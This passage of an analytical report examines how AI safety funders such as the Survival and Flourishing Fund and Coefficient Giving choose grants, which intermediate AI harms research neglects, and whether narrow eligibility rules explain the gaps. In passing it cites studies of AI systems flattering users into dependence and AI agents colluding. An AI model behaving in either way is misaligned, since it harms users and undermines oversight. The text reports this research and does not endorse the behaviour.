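The fund drew up a list of candidates with the donor and, for the specialised panels, sought people who held the relevant value. Evaluators discussed applications and revised their curves as the round progressed. The panels therefore differed in membership, money and influence at once. A proper experiment would have assigned evaluators to panels at random, given the panels equal budgets, and kept evaluators from seeing one another's choices.

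They also crossed track lines so much in 2025 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund called the distinctions between panels less meaningful. Its second breakdown, by what applicants had asked for, gives a very different impression of fairness:

| What the application targeted | Recommended in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Neither fairness nor freedom | $18.91 million |
| Both | $10.71 million |
| Fairness only | $3.60 million |
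| Freedom only | $1.11 million |

Applications that mentioned fairness, with or without freedom, received $14.3 million, or 42% of the total, although the Fairness panel recommended grants worth only 5%. Even applications that targeted fairness alone received twice the value of the grants that panel recommended. This is partly because applicants could easily flag their work for both panels. Neither 5% nor 42% is a reliable estimate of how much the fund spends on fairness.

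Some evaluators may also have entered curves that didn't express their opinions. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, the 2026 evaluator describes a colleague whose curves at first gave no value to granting any applicant more than $1.7 million. After a discussion, the colleague changed them for some applicants. A commenter who might have been that colleague wrote that the original choice made more sense in context. The fund asked evaluators to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals and form opinions on at least 50. The 2026 evaluator doesn't recall reading any application in full, and says that evaluators often relied on AI summaries.

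Such shortcuts could put an unusual subject at a disadvantage, since an evaluator with a minute for each application may favour familiar names. The fund's method partly protects against this because a grant needs only one enthusiastic evaluator to recommend it, whereas a committee that sought agreement might reject anything most members found odd.

### Changes from 2024 to 2026

The Fairness panel's choices were more distinctive in 2024 than in 2025. In 2024, seven of its recipients had no support from the other two panels or the averaged curves. They included Brown University's AI Governance Lab and the work of Emma Pierson, a computer scientist who studies inequality and health. The seven received $1.45 million, which was 64% of the panel's money and almost 8% of the round. In 2025 there were three such recipients, and they received 28% of the panel's money and 1.5% of the round.

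The decline may not mean that such work became harder to fund. The applicants changed, and Irene Solaiman is the only person publicly named as a Fairness evaluator in both years. The fund didn't publish any stricter rules that would explain the difference. With only a handful of grants across two rounds, one new evaluator's opinions could account for much of it. The comparison also leaves out other money the fund distributed in 2024, such as $4.1 million for a separate round on secure computer hardware.

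The 2026 round may be more informative because it attracted far more proposals than the previous year's. The fund expected to announce its main recommendations in September, but they did not appear to be public by early December. Some money had already gone out as speculation grants, of which the fund's advisers approved more than $8 million in April and May.

The 2026 list may also be harder to compare with earlier ones. According to the critic, the fund has tried out new eligibility policies, some of them meant to keep advocacy from taking a large share of its grants. Groups such as Encode could therefore receive less, even if the evaluators thought as highly of them as before. The freed money might go to researchers who study the same harms but don't campaign.

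## Which intermediate harms are under-studied, and are funding rules the cause?

Grant records seldom name the harm a project will study, but nearly every paper has a title and an abstract. Several teams have used titles and abstracts to work out which harms researchers study and which they neglect. None of the teams linked papers to the eligibility rules of the grants that funded them, so any explanation of why a harm is neglected must rely on less direct evidence.

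### Research on AI in use

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI by five AI companies and six American universities. The papers appeared between January 2020 and March 2025. The team searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks that arise once people use a system, and divided credit for joint papers according to how many authors each institution had. Some of the results were:

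| Subject | University papers | Share of all university papers | Company papers | Share of all company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Errors, such as invented facts | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Effects on behaviour | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |

None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with AI. All the high-risk subjects together, including three that the table omits, made up 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers.

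The search could have missed relevant work. The keywords for behaviour included "addictive", "persuasive" and "sycophancy" (telling users what they want to hear), but not "dependence" or "loneliness". University papers also had to contain a term such as "language model" or "GPT" to enter the sample, and a psychologist writing about AI companions might not use any of these terms. The four-week chatbot trial by Fang and colleagues came out in March 2025, the last month the search covered.

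In other ways, the search was too broad. It counted any paper that mentioned "financial" as a finance paper, and Strauss and colleagues classed only 18% of the finance papers as safety or reliability research. Still, if these eleven institutions had produced a large literature on addictive chatbots, the search would probably have found some of it.

### Subjects that both fields study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. They drew up a list of risks for each field and labelled every paper with up to three risks. Some subjects appeared almost entirely in one field. For example, people who can't appeal against an automated decision got much attention only in ethics papers, and AI agents that collude got much attention only in safety papers.

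They also found subjects that both fields study. They didn't sort these by how the harm grows, but several could involve accumulating or escalating harm:

- *Changing conditions*: a model becomes less accurate or less fair as the world drifts away from its training data.
- *Misunderstanding*: people and AI systems misread each other, or biases emerge only once a system is in use.
- *Malicious use*: people trick models into breaking their rules, poison training data or impersonate others with deepfakes.
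- *Weak governance*: countries fail to coordinate their rules, which could let a local problem spread.
- *Competition*: developers and states neglect precautions because they fear falling behind.
- *Collective failure*: many AI systems collude, or fail at the same time for the same reason.

The last two come from a closer analysis, in which a language model coded the full texts of 163 papers that either engaged seriously with the other field or combined its concerns with their own. Only six dealt with collective failure, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider an important and underexplored subject for the two fields to work on together. A larger number of papers study it within a single field, so the count of six covers only the overlap between the fields.

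The remaining 95% of papers neither engaged with the other field nor combined the two sets of concerns. This gap is less serious than it sounds, since someone can do good work on biased hiring software without discussing loss of control over AI. The two fields' abstracts have also become more similar over the years, though AI writing tools may explain some of the recent change.

### Who writes with whom

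Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied collaborations instead of research topics. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. Papers that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and those that matched both as mixed. They classified authors the same way, using all their papers in the sample.

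They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. In this network, 83.1% of the links joined two authors of the same kind, a tendency known as *homophily*. But 51% of the authors were mixed, and the definition of homophily doesn't make clear how links to them were counted. The 83.1% may therefore describe only links between authors who keep to one field.

A few authors provide many of the connections between the two communities. Suppose Alice writes only about safety, Carol only about ethics, and Bob has written one paper with each of them. The shortest chain of co-authors from Alice to Carol runs through Bob. In the real network, the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58% of the shortest chains between safety authors and ethics authors. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, homophily rose to 85.8%.

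However, a few prolific people connect almost any research field. To check for this, Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random and measured again. The top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains, so the divide between the fields explains little of that group's importance.

The distance between the communities is also modest. A chain of five or fewer links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. It connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher could, on average, reach a slightly larger share of safety researchers than of other ethics researchers.

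Even a deep divide in co-authorship would not show that a subject is missing. Two groups could both study chatbot dependence for ten years without ever writing a paper together, and homophily would be 100% with no gap in subjects. A subject could also be missing without any divide, if everyone collaborated freely but nobody studied dependence. The keywords are another problem, because "misinformation" and "job automation" are on the ethics list and "loss of control" is on the safety list, so work on an intermediate harm can be classified under either field depending on its wording.

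A divide between two research communities would not by itself show that funding caused it. Roytburg and Miller mention separate funding streams, conferences and university departments as sustaining the divide, but they did not measure the effect of any of these. Researchers tend to write with their colleagues, their students and people they meet at conferences, so two communities could form even if one foundation funded everyone. To detect an effect of funding, a study would have to follow authors before and after they won a grant with narrow terms, and compare them with similar authors who just missed out.

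### Lists of risks and experts' priorities

Published lists of AI risks offer another way to look for gaps. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gathered such lists into a database, and the March 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced nine new frameworks and about 200 new risk categories in December 2025.

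The average framework covers only 8 of the repository's 24 types of risk. More than 75% of frameworks cover socioeconomic and environmental harm, but about five frameworks (7%) cover risks from many interacting AI systems, and just 3% cover the welfare of AI systems.

These are counts of frameworks, not research, and a framework can list a risk that nobody has investigated. Slattery and colleagues also left out frameworks about a single category of risk, so they may not have counted one devoted to failures among AI agents. The database doesn't record how likely or severe the risks are or how one affects another, which someone looking for escalating harm would most want to know.

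Experts' opinions give a different picture of risks from interacting systems. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research by how much they would reduce severe harm from AI and how much progress $10 million could buy in two years. All the areas concerning interactions among AI agents ranked in the top 30. But only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and each rated only the areas they knew. Security in multi-agent systems scored 4.57 out of 5 for importance from seven people, and the top-ranked area, forecasting what larger models will be able to do, scored 5 from three.

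The survey defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. These thresholds are far below a global catastrophe, so many intermediate harms could qualify. The definition doesn't specify whether the damage must come from one event. If dependence on chatbots cost 100 million people $100 each, the total would be $10 billion.

But respondents could not rate research on dependence, because O'Brien and colleagues restricted the survey to technical work on models and their immediate surroundings and left social and governance research for future surveys. A funder who used the ranking as a guide to all AI research would overlook those subjects, even though no expert had judged them unimportant.

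### Which harms are neglected

| Harm | Signs of neglect | Signs of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on chatbots | Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction or relationships with AI | Large experiments have appeared since early 2025 |
| Failures among many AI systems | 7% of frameworks in the database of Slattery and colleagues; six papers that cross the two fields | High ratings from a few experts; a dedicated funding call in 2026 |
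| Misinformation | Eight company papers | 53 papers from six universities |
| Lost jobs and inequality | None in these counts | Most frameworks cover socioeconomic harm |
| Discrimination | Companies publish little on it | A major subject of AI ethics research |

More than one source suggests that the first two harms in the table are neglected, though for dependence that evidence is already out of date. Bo and colleagues, who surveyed and interviewed researchers about studies of people, note a recent increase in large experiments on emotional reliance and flattery. In one that they cite, Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) reported that flattering AI makes people less inclined to help others and more dependent on it. Most of the experiments described so far lasted weeks, so evidence about years of use remains scarce.

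Discrimination is well studied, and was among the risks in more than a third of the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed as disengaged from the other field. But its gradual effects can still be neglected. For example, a hundred one-time audits of hiring software don't show how ten years of small disadvantages affect someone's career.

Some of the slowest harms include errors that build up in an agency's files and people no longer believing genuine recordings. None of these sources counted how many studies examine them. Such research may be rare, but that is currently a guess.

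### Could grant rules have caused the gaps?

The eligibility rules in the calls compared earlier with the five sample projects can't explain much of a gap that built up from 2020 onwards. Those calls all date from 2024 or later, and Strauss and colleagues' sample ends in March 2025. Researchers have to win a grant, recruit participants and write up their results before a study appears. Funders' older preferences could have contributed, since Open Philanthropy had said by 2016 that it was more interested in larger effects.

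Comparing companies with universities gives a rough test of whether eligibility rules are the main reason effects on behaviour are neglected. Researchers at AI companies are salaried and don't need to satisfy a foundation, so if the rules were the main reason, university researchers should have neglected these effects more. But the share of research on them was about 0.4% in both groups, and universities had a slightly higher share across all the high-risk subjects. Something else must explain the neglect at companies, and it may have affected universities too. However, companies also have a motive to avoid bad news about their products, so the same low share could have a different cause in each group.

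### Missing data and slow methods

A lack of data is one plausible cause. AI companies can see how millions of people use their systems, while outside researchers mostly rely on databases of reported incidents and a few public sets of conversations. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have good commercial reasons to keep their data secret, because detailed logs could expose bias or manipulation and lead to lawsuits.

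If data were the main obstacle, researchers would neglect the harms that require company logs and study the others. Dependence on chatbots at least partly fits this pattern. Failures among AI agents don't, because they are under-studied even though researchers can simulate them without company logs, as Vaid and Ross's team did in 2026. But these agents are fairly new, so research on them may simply have started late.

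A better test would be for a company to open its logs while funders kept their rules the same. If studies of dependence then became much more common, the lack of data would have been a greater obstacle than the rules. Strauss and colleagues suggest giving academics limited samples of logs, giving accredited auditors fuller access under confidentiality agreements, and letting regulators demand the rest.

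Slow, expensive methods are another plausible cause. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, researchers rated how much each barrier had affected their studies of people, from 0 for no impact to 4 for a high impact:

| Barrier | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 |
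| Effect on publications | 1.0 |
| Effect on career | 0.9 |

One interviewee had designed a study of how people interact with AI, estimated to cost $300,000, but couldn't run it after losing a major grant. Another put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000. The second interviewee also knew someone who ran large studies of people and wanted to go back to testing models, which can give a good result in a few months.

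If cost and time are the obstacle, there should be short studies of a harm but not long ones, whereas a rule that banned the subject would discourage both. The research on chatbots, with several four-week trials and a one-year survey, looks more like the result of cost and time. However, a funder's limit on project length is also an eligibility rule. The British systemic grants lasted only 12 months, which would have ruled out a long study however much money or patience the researchers had. A funder could separate the effect of its length limit from the effects of cost and time by raising the limit without raising its budget and seeing whether applicants proposed longer studies.

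### Careers and training

Researchers may also avoid studying people because other work is better for their careers. The low ratings for career and publication effects suggest that this is not a leading cause, but it can matter a great deal to individual researchers. A doctoral student told Bo and colleagues that their adviser wanted only better test scores. The student planned to fit questions about society into a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research.

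In the figures from Strauss and colleagues, university papers on behaviour were cited less than university papers overall (an average of about 12 citations each, compared with 22), but company papers on behaviour were cited more than company papers overall (about 97, compared with 78). There were only 22 papers on behaviour altogether, so a single popular one could change the result. A more informative test would be whether people who don't depend on publications choose neglected subjects more often. Government staff are a possible example, since AISI employees helped to run the large chatbot trials described earlier, but one project can't establish a pattern.

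There may also be too few people with the right training. Technical researchers rated uncertainty about methods at 1.9, while those who study AI's social effects rated it at 0.9. If this shortage were severe, a generous call on a neglected subject would attract few applicants, but OpenAI's call on mental health and the British systemic grants both attracted far more than they could fund. Myers found that it is hard for scientists to change direction, so most of these applicants had probably worked on something similar before. The number of applicants doesn't show how many were well qualified, but it suggests that money was scarcer than willing researchers.

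### Industry funding and shared beliefs

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the acknowledgments of papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of the papers, public or non-profit bodies funded 51%, and the other 39% named no funder. The company-funded share peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% by 2022.

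Ten per cent may understate the companies' influence. Acknowledgments don't usually mention the salaries of authors who work for a company. Also, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with public or non-profit funding, so company-funded papers may influence what other researchers choose to study.

Gnewuch and Ruas sorted the papers by branch of AI research, such as computer vision, and not by harm. They have published their data and code, so someone could label the papers by harm. If company money discourages research on harmful products, such research should be rarest among company-funded papers. If foundations' eligibility rules matter more, this research should be rarer among foundation-funded papers than among those with no funder. The comparison would work best for cheap research, such as theory or tests of existing models, because people without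 a grant can't afford a large study of users on any subject.

Shared beliefs may also influence which harms get studied. Strauss and colleagues argue that ideas about existential risk spread from a few thinkers to company laboratories and later to university centres, drawing attention towards the dangers of the model itself. If funders and researchers share those ideas, the research will match the funding rules even if no researcher reads them. The effect of beliefs is hard to separate from the effect of the rules, because funders often change their rules for reasons that also persuade researchers.

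### Testing the rules directly

The best opportunities to test whether funding rules are the cause come from rule changes that researchers didn't choose and mostly didn't agree with. One is the US National Science Foundation's April 2025 restriction on misinformation research. An economist could count misinformation papers by American groups that had relied on the agency and by similar European groups, before and after the change. If the two counts followed the same trend until 2025 and only the American count then fell, the rule would be the most likely cause.

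Existing datasets end too early for this. The one Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used stops in July 2025, less than three months after the change, when most of the papers being published were based on work finished earlier. The result would also concern a rule about the purpose of research, so it wouldn't show how researchers respond when a funder asks for relevance to a catastrophe.

Coefficient Giving's 2026 call on health and economic growth could help show whether funding rules affect which harms get studied, because it paid for work on harms short of a catastrophe. If the organisation shared the applications confidentially, researchers could compare what successful and narrowly rejected applicants studied over the next few years, which would show whether the money changed their subjects. Researchers would also need to know what the applicants had worked on before to learn whether the new rule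 had attracted people who would otherwise have stayed away.

The wording of funding calls may also affect which harms get studied. Bo and colleagues argue that calls framed in technical terms discourage researchers from proposing studies of people, and give OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the British Alignment Project as examples. Their survey didn't ask about wording, so it doesn't test this claim. One interviewee who reviews grants had seen funders become more open to research on AI's social effects.

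A funder could test the argument cheaply in its next call for proposals. It would show half the visitors to its website a technical description of the programme and the other half a broader one, keep the eligibility rules the same for both groups, and count how many people in each group proposed to study users.

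## Are there good reasons for narrow eligibility rules?

Funders have given several reasons for keeping their eligibility rules narrow, and most are reasonable for a single funder. A funder that widened its rules would have to judge proposals about harms that it considers less important and that its staff know little about.

### Why funders specialise

The first reason is the scale of the harm. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen explain that Coefficient Giving concentrates on "the highest-stakes risks", such as catastrophic misuse of AI or loss of control over it. They believe this is the most important way for the organisation to help society benefit from AI. A catastrophe doesn't have to be likely to justify this focus. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to critics who want to put existential risk aside, argues that the larger the possible harm, the lower the probability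 at which people should take it seriously. However, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about how likely these threats are may make other causes more attractive.

Funders also argue that nobody else will pay. Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) describes preventing AI catastrophes as a public good, meaning everyone benefits whether or not they pay, so markets provide too little of it. It adds that competition gives AI companies a reason to underinvest in safety and that governments have been slow to respond. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limit climate change in 2023 as they gave to AI safety and security in 2024.

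That gap has probably narrowed, since Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The argument about markets also applies to many lesser harms because a company has little to gain from, for example, a study showing that its chatbot makes people lonely.

A more practical reason is that reviewers have limited knowledge, which Coefficient Giving admitted had biased its list of technical research areas. Limited knowledge makes a list of priorities less reliable, but it is a fair reason for an eligibility rule. A reviewer who can tell a good test for hidden goals from a bad one may not notice that a survey of chatbot users has no baseline. In EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019), Oliver Habryka, an evaluator at the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk, wrote that he didn't think he could evaluate work that mainly aimed to influence public conversation.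 He said he therefore wouldn't be able to recommend grants for it.

Narrow calls also make proposals easier to compare. Reviewers can rank 20 plans for testing AI agents by how realistic the tests are and what they cost. If the proposals also include a user survey and a history of factory regulation, the ranking depends much more on the reviewers' tastes. A broad call also tends to attract more applicants for the same money, and most of them will spend time on proposals that don't get funded.

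Finally, donors can check whether a narrow fund did what it promised. Habryka gives the example of a charity that buys bednets to prevent malaria. If it spent 10% of its money on religious leaders who preach good principles, donors would feel it had broken an agreement, even if the preaching did some good. But he warns that organisations under pressure to be easy to check may choose work that looks good to donors over work that does more good.

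### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Many catastrophic-risk funders compare causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. One version of the method estimates the value of an extra $1 million by multiplying three numbers:

- *Importance*: the value of solving the whole problem.
- *Tractability*: the share of the problem that a 1% increase in funding would solve.
- *Neglectedness*: the percentage by which the extra $1 million would increase the problem's funding.

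The figures below are invented:

| | AI catastrophe | Dependence on chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Value of solving the whole problem | 10,000 points | 500 points |
| Share solved by 1% more funding | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Current funding | $500 million | $10 million |
| Increase from an extra $1 million | 0.2% | 10% |
| Value of the extra $1 million | 0.2 points | 1 point |

Preventing the catastrophe is 20 times as important, but extra money does five times as much good when spent on dependence research. That advantage disappears once dependence research has $50 million, because another $1 million then increases its funding by only 2% and is worth 0.2 points, the same as $1 million spent on preventing the catastrophe. A funder that trusted these figures would support dependence research up to about that level.

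If the catastrophe were worth 100,000 points instead of 10,000, the extra $1 million would be worth 2 points there, and the funder would choose to fund work on the catastrophe from the start. The funder's choice depends heavily on importance, which is the hardest of the three factors to estimate.

An eligibility rule takes the method's comparison of whole problems and applies it to every proposal. An excellent study of a lower-ranked problem might do more good than a mediocre study of a higher-ranked one, but a funder with a strict rule would never consider the excellent study. Coefficient Giving has similarly told other donors that it could typically recommend grants it believed were two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its largest funding partner. One reason was that some outstanding opportunities fell outside Good Ventures' scope.

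That estimate comes from an appeal for more donors, and the appeal's example of work outside the scope is work by conservative policy groups, not research on lesser harms. Still, the estimate means a funder's limits can exclude projects its own advisers rate highly.

### How two funders can leave a project to each other

Specialisation works well if each funder is right about what the others will pay for. Suppose a study of chatbot dependence costs $500,000. A health funder and an AI safety funder each think its results would be worth as much as $800,000 of their usual grants, but each thinks the study is really the other's business. The table shows what one funder gains, assuming that a funder that commits pays the full cost:

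| This funder's choice | If the other pays | If the other doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Leave it to the other | $800,000 | $0 |

If the funder thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will pay for the study, not paying is worth $400,000 on average, compared with $300,000 for paying. The other funder reasons the same way, so neither pays, although either would have paid had it known the other wouldn't. This happens whenever both put the chance above 37.5%.

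The AI safety funder and the health funder each need to know whether the other has received the application, what it decided and why. More detail about the study wouldn't help them. If the AI safety funder learns that the health funder rejected the study as outside its remit, it no longer has a reason to wait. If the health funder rejected the study because the survey was badly designed, the AI safety funder may want to reject it too.

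If each funder values the results at only $400,000, neither should pay $500,000 alone, but both would gain by paying half. Information isn't enough in this case. They need an agreement, or a promise by one to match the other's money. Something like this already happens informally. Many of Coefficient Giving's main grantees want any single source, such as Good Ventures, to provide only a minority of their money, so a dollar from another donor can let them accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. A donor who doesn't know this will underestimate what a grant can achieve.

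### AlgorithmWatch's objections

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) disputes the estimates of importance themselves. It is a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. It mainly criticizes longtermism, which it defines as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions.

Their central objection is that no present harm can outweigh even a 1% chance of affecting virtually infinite future generations, if that chance is included in the calculation. This would be like writing an enormous number in the first row of the table above. They add that the probabilities are experts' personal judgements about something unprecedented, and that human dignity can't be converted into points.

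Loi and colleagues also suspect that longtermist methods underrate harms with complicated causes. Their example, a clear case of escalating harm, is that human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to coordinate, and societies that can't coordinate fail to deal with existential threats. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, but say longtermists give it far less attention.

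There is a good reason to discount such chains. If each of the three steps has a 30% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has less than a 3% chance of happening. But a catastrophe from misaligned AI also requires several things to go wrong, so a fair reviewer would discount both. Loi and colleagues accept that empirical research would be needed to establish how common this bias is.

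They go too far when they write that longtermists can't treat present harms as comparably important without abandoning their method. With finite numbers, a neglected lesser harm can take priority, as dependence did in the example. Coefficient Giving's 2026 call on health and economic growth shows that a funder concerned with catastrophe can set money aside for smaller harms. Its arguments about markets, competition and slow governments don't depend on how many people will live in the distant future.

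### An argument over a bridge

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), who led the two Cambridge centres described earlier, object to separating near-term from long-term concerns. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, they argue that today's policies, research directions and collaborations could significantly affect long-term outcomes, so people worried about the distant future should pay attention to these present-day choices. They also argue that people working on present problems could learn from the forecasting and contingency planning of those focused on the long term. If they are right, a rule that excludes present-day harms may exclude some of the best ways to prevent later ones.

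Habryka criticised their essay at length in the Long-Term Future Fund's August 2019 grant report, when discussing a $75,080 grant to Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at one of the two centres. The grant funded a year's work that included studying links between short- and long-term AI policy. She argued in her application that present problems could lead directly to extreme outcomes, for example if automated surveillance led to authoritarian rule. She also argued that they could make society less able to handle other threats, for example if disinformation undermined collective decisions.

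Habryka objected to Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh listing both mass unemployment and loss of control over AI as long-term concerns, because he thought the stakes differed by orders of magnitude. He also feared that linking extreme risks to disputes over jobs would draw those risks into existing political fights and make cooperation harder.

One argument for narrow eligibility rules comes from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who described a temptation for people seeking grants. An applicant could argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. All of that may be true, but a project can affect the risk of a catastrophe without affecting it much.

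In the comments, Whittlestone replied that they probably had some fundamental differences in approach, but that much of the disagreement might come from misunderstanding. Her 2020 paper with Prunkl separates how extreme an effect is from when it occurs. This distinction helps answer the objection about unemployment, but it doesn't settle how strong a link to catastrophe a funder should require.

### Does extreme risk crowd out present harms?

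Some critics make the stronger claim that talk of extinction diverts attention and money from harms people already suffer. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about attention in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none.

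In the first and third experiments, headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't lower their ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm. The second experiment had the one worrying result, as people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests, and the third and largest experiment found no such drop.

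The experiments are good evidence against a simple form of distraction, but participants answered after reading a handful of headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. Talk of extinction may also be a poor way to hold the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when messages deal with closer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships or mental health.

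*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) judges the distraction claim "largely unsupported". It points to Californian laws on deepfakes and cites a 2023 forum analysis, which looked at funding as well as attention. That analysis found that online searches for AI ethics advocates and organisations mostly held steady or grew after existential risk became prominent in spring 2023. The Ford Foundation's support for two such organisations also grew:

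| Recipient | 2021 grant | August 2023 grant | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over five years | $1.33 million over three years | From $114,000 to $443,000 |
| Distributed AI Research Institute | $1 million over three years | $1.1 million over two years | From $333,000 to $550,000 |

These figures make an immediate collapse in funding unlikely, but some crowding out is still possible. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have planned the 2023 grants before the debate grew. Interest in AI of every kind was also rising quickly, so the two organisations might have received even more without the talk of extinction.

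### Why attention and budgets differ

The participants in the experiments could give every harm a high rating, but a funder has to divide a limited budget. So public concern about both kinds of harm doesn't guarantee funding for both. A large budget for catastrophic risk also doesn't mean that research on present harms has lost funding, because the money might never have been available for it.

In a passage reproduced in *Long-Term Future Fund*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that if the fund stopped supporting long-term AI research, it would probably fund work on nuclear war, pandemics or other existential risks instead of near-term AI projects. This is one observer's guess about donors, but it fits how large funders assign budgets to cause areas.

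Crowding out is more likely where the same budget could pay for either kind of work. A government AI institute might have to choose between studying welfare offices and studying misaligned models, and a university department with one vacancy can't hire specialists in both. Researchers' time is also limited. Hoes and Gilardi measured none of this, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that their results don't settle questions about funding and expertise.

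### Four remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | Problem it could solve |
|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons for rejection | A little staff time, or a lot for full explanations | Funders wait for each other |
| Joint review | Reviewers' time at two or more funders | One funder's staff can't judge part of a project |
| Shared call | Negotiation over terms | A project is worth half its cost to each funder, but not all of it |
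| Fund for intermediate harms | New money and staff | Eligible projects outnumber the available grants |

A funder could give brief reasons for rejection with little effort. It could mark each refusal as "outside our remit", "good, but we ran out of money" or "weak plan", and pass the mark to other funders if the applicant agrees. Open Philanthropy has already let applicants say whether it may share their materials with other potential funders. Full explanations take much more time. The Long-Term Future Fund published long accounts of its grants in August 2019, but by that November, according to Habryka in *Long-Term Future Fund*, the fund hadn't had enough time to write in the same detail. Those accounts covered only successful applications, which are usually far fewer than the rejected ones. It is also unclear how often a shared reason would lead another funder to pay for the work.

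The Whittlestone grant is a small piece of evidence for joint review. Habryka wrote that the fund might not have made the grant if he had decided alone, but other managers were more enthusiastic. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's three panels also chose somewhat different recipients, though this was not a controlled comparison. Reviewers from a health funder and an AI safety funder would probably disagree more than colleagues do, and each could catch mistakes that the other missed. They would need to be able to fund a project that only one side strongly supports, because requiring both to approve could make the rules even narrower.

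Funders can share a call without agreeing on why a project matters. *Bridging the gap* proposes that the two camps use an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal concept in which people agree on what to do but not necessarily on why. One funder might support the bank simulation to help prevent a global collapse, and another to protect small savers.

Funders that pool their money can still issue narrow calls. The Frontier Model Forum says the remaining money in the pooled AI Safety Fund will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects" on urgent bottlenecks. The joint call on multi-agent safety had five partners but excluded work on unequal access to agents. Partners may find it easiest to agree on subjects they all already support.

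A fund for intermediate harms is the most expensive remedy, but it would do the most to relieve the shortage of money. Demand seems strong, since the British systemic grants, the closest precedent, were heavily oversubscribed. The fund could backfire if other funders saw it as a reason to reject more borderline projects. In the earlier example, each funder stops funding a project once it thinks the chance that someone else will fund it is above 37.5%. If the new fund could afford only one eligible project in 15, many of the projects left to it would get nothing, so it would need to tell other funders quickly which projects it had turned down.

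Existing funders could also widen their programmes, which would avoid the cost of setting up a new organisation. Coefficient Giving said in October 2025 that it expected to broaden the scope of its AI grants over time, though it didn't promise to include lesser harms.
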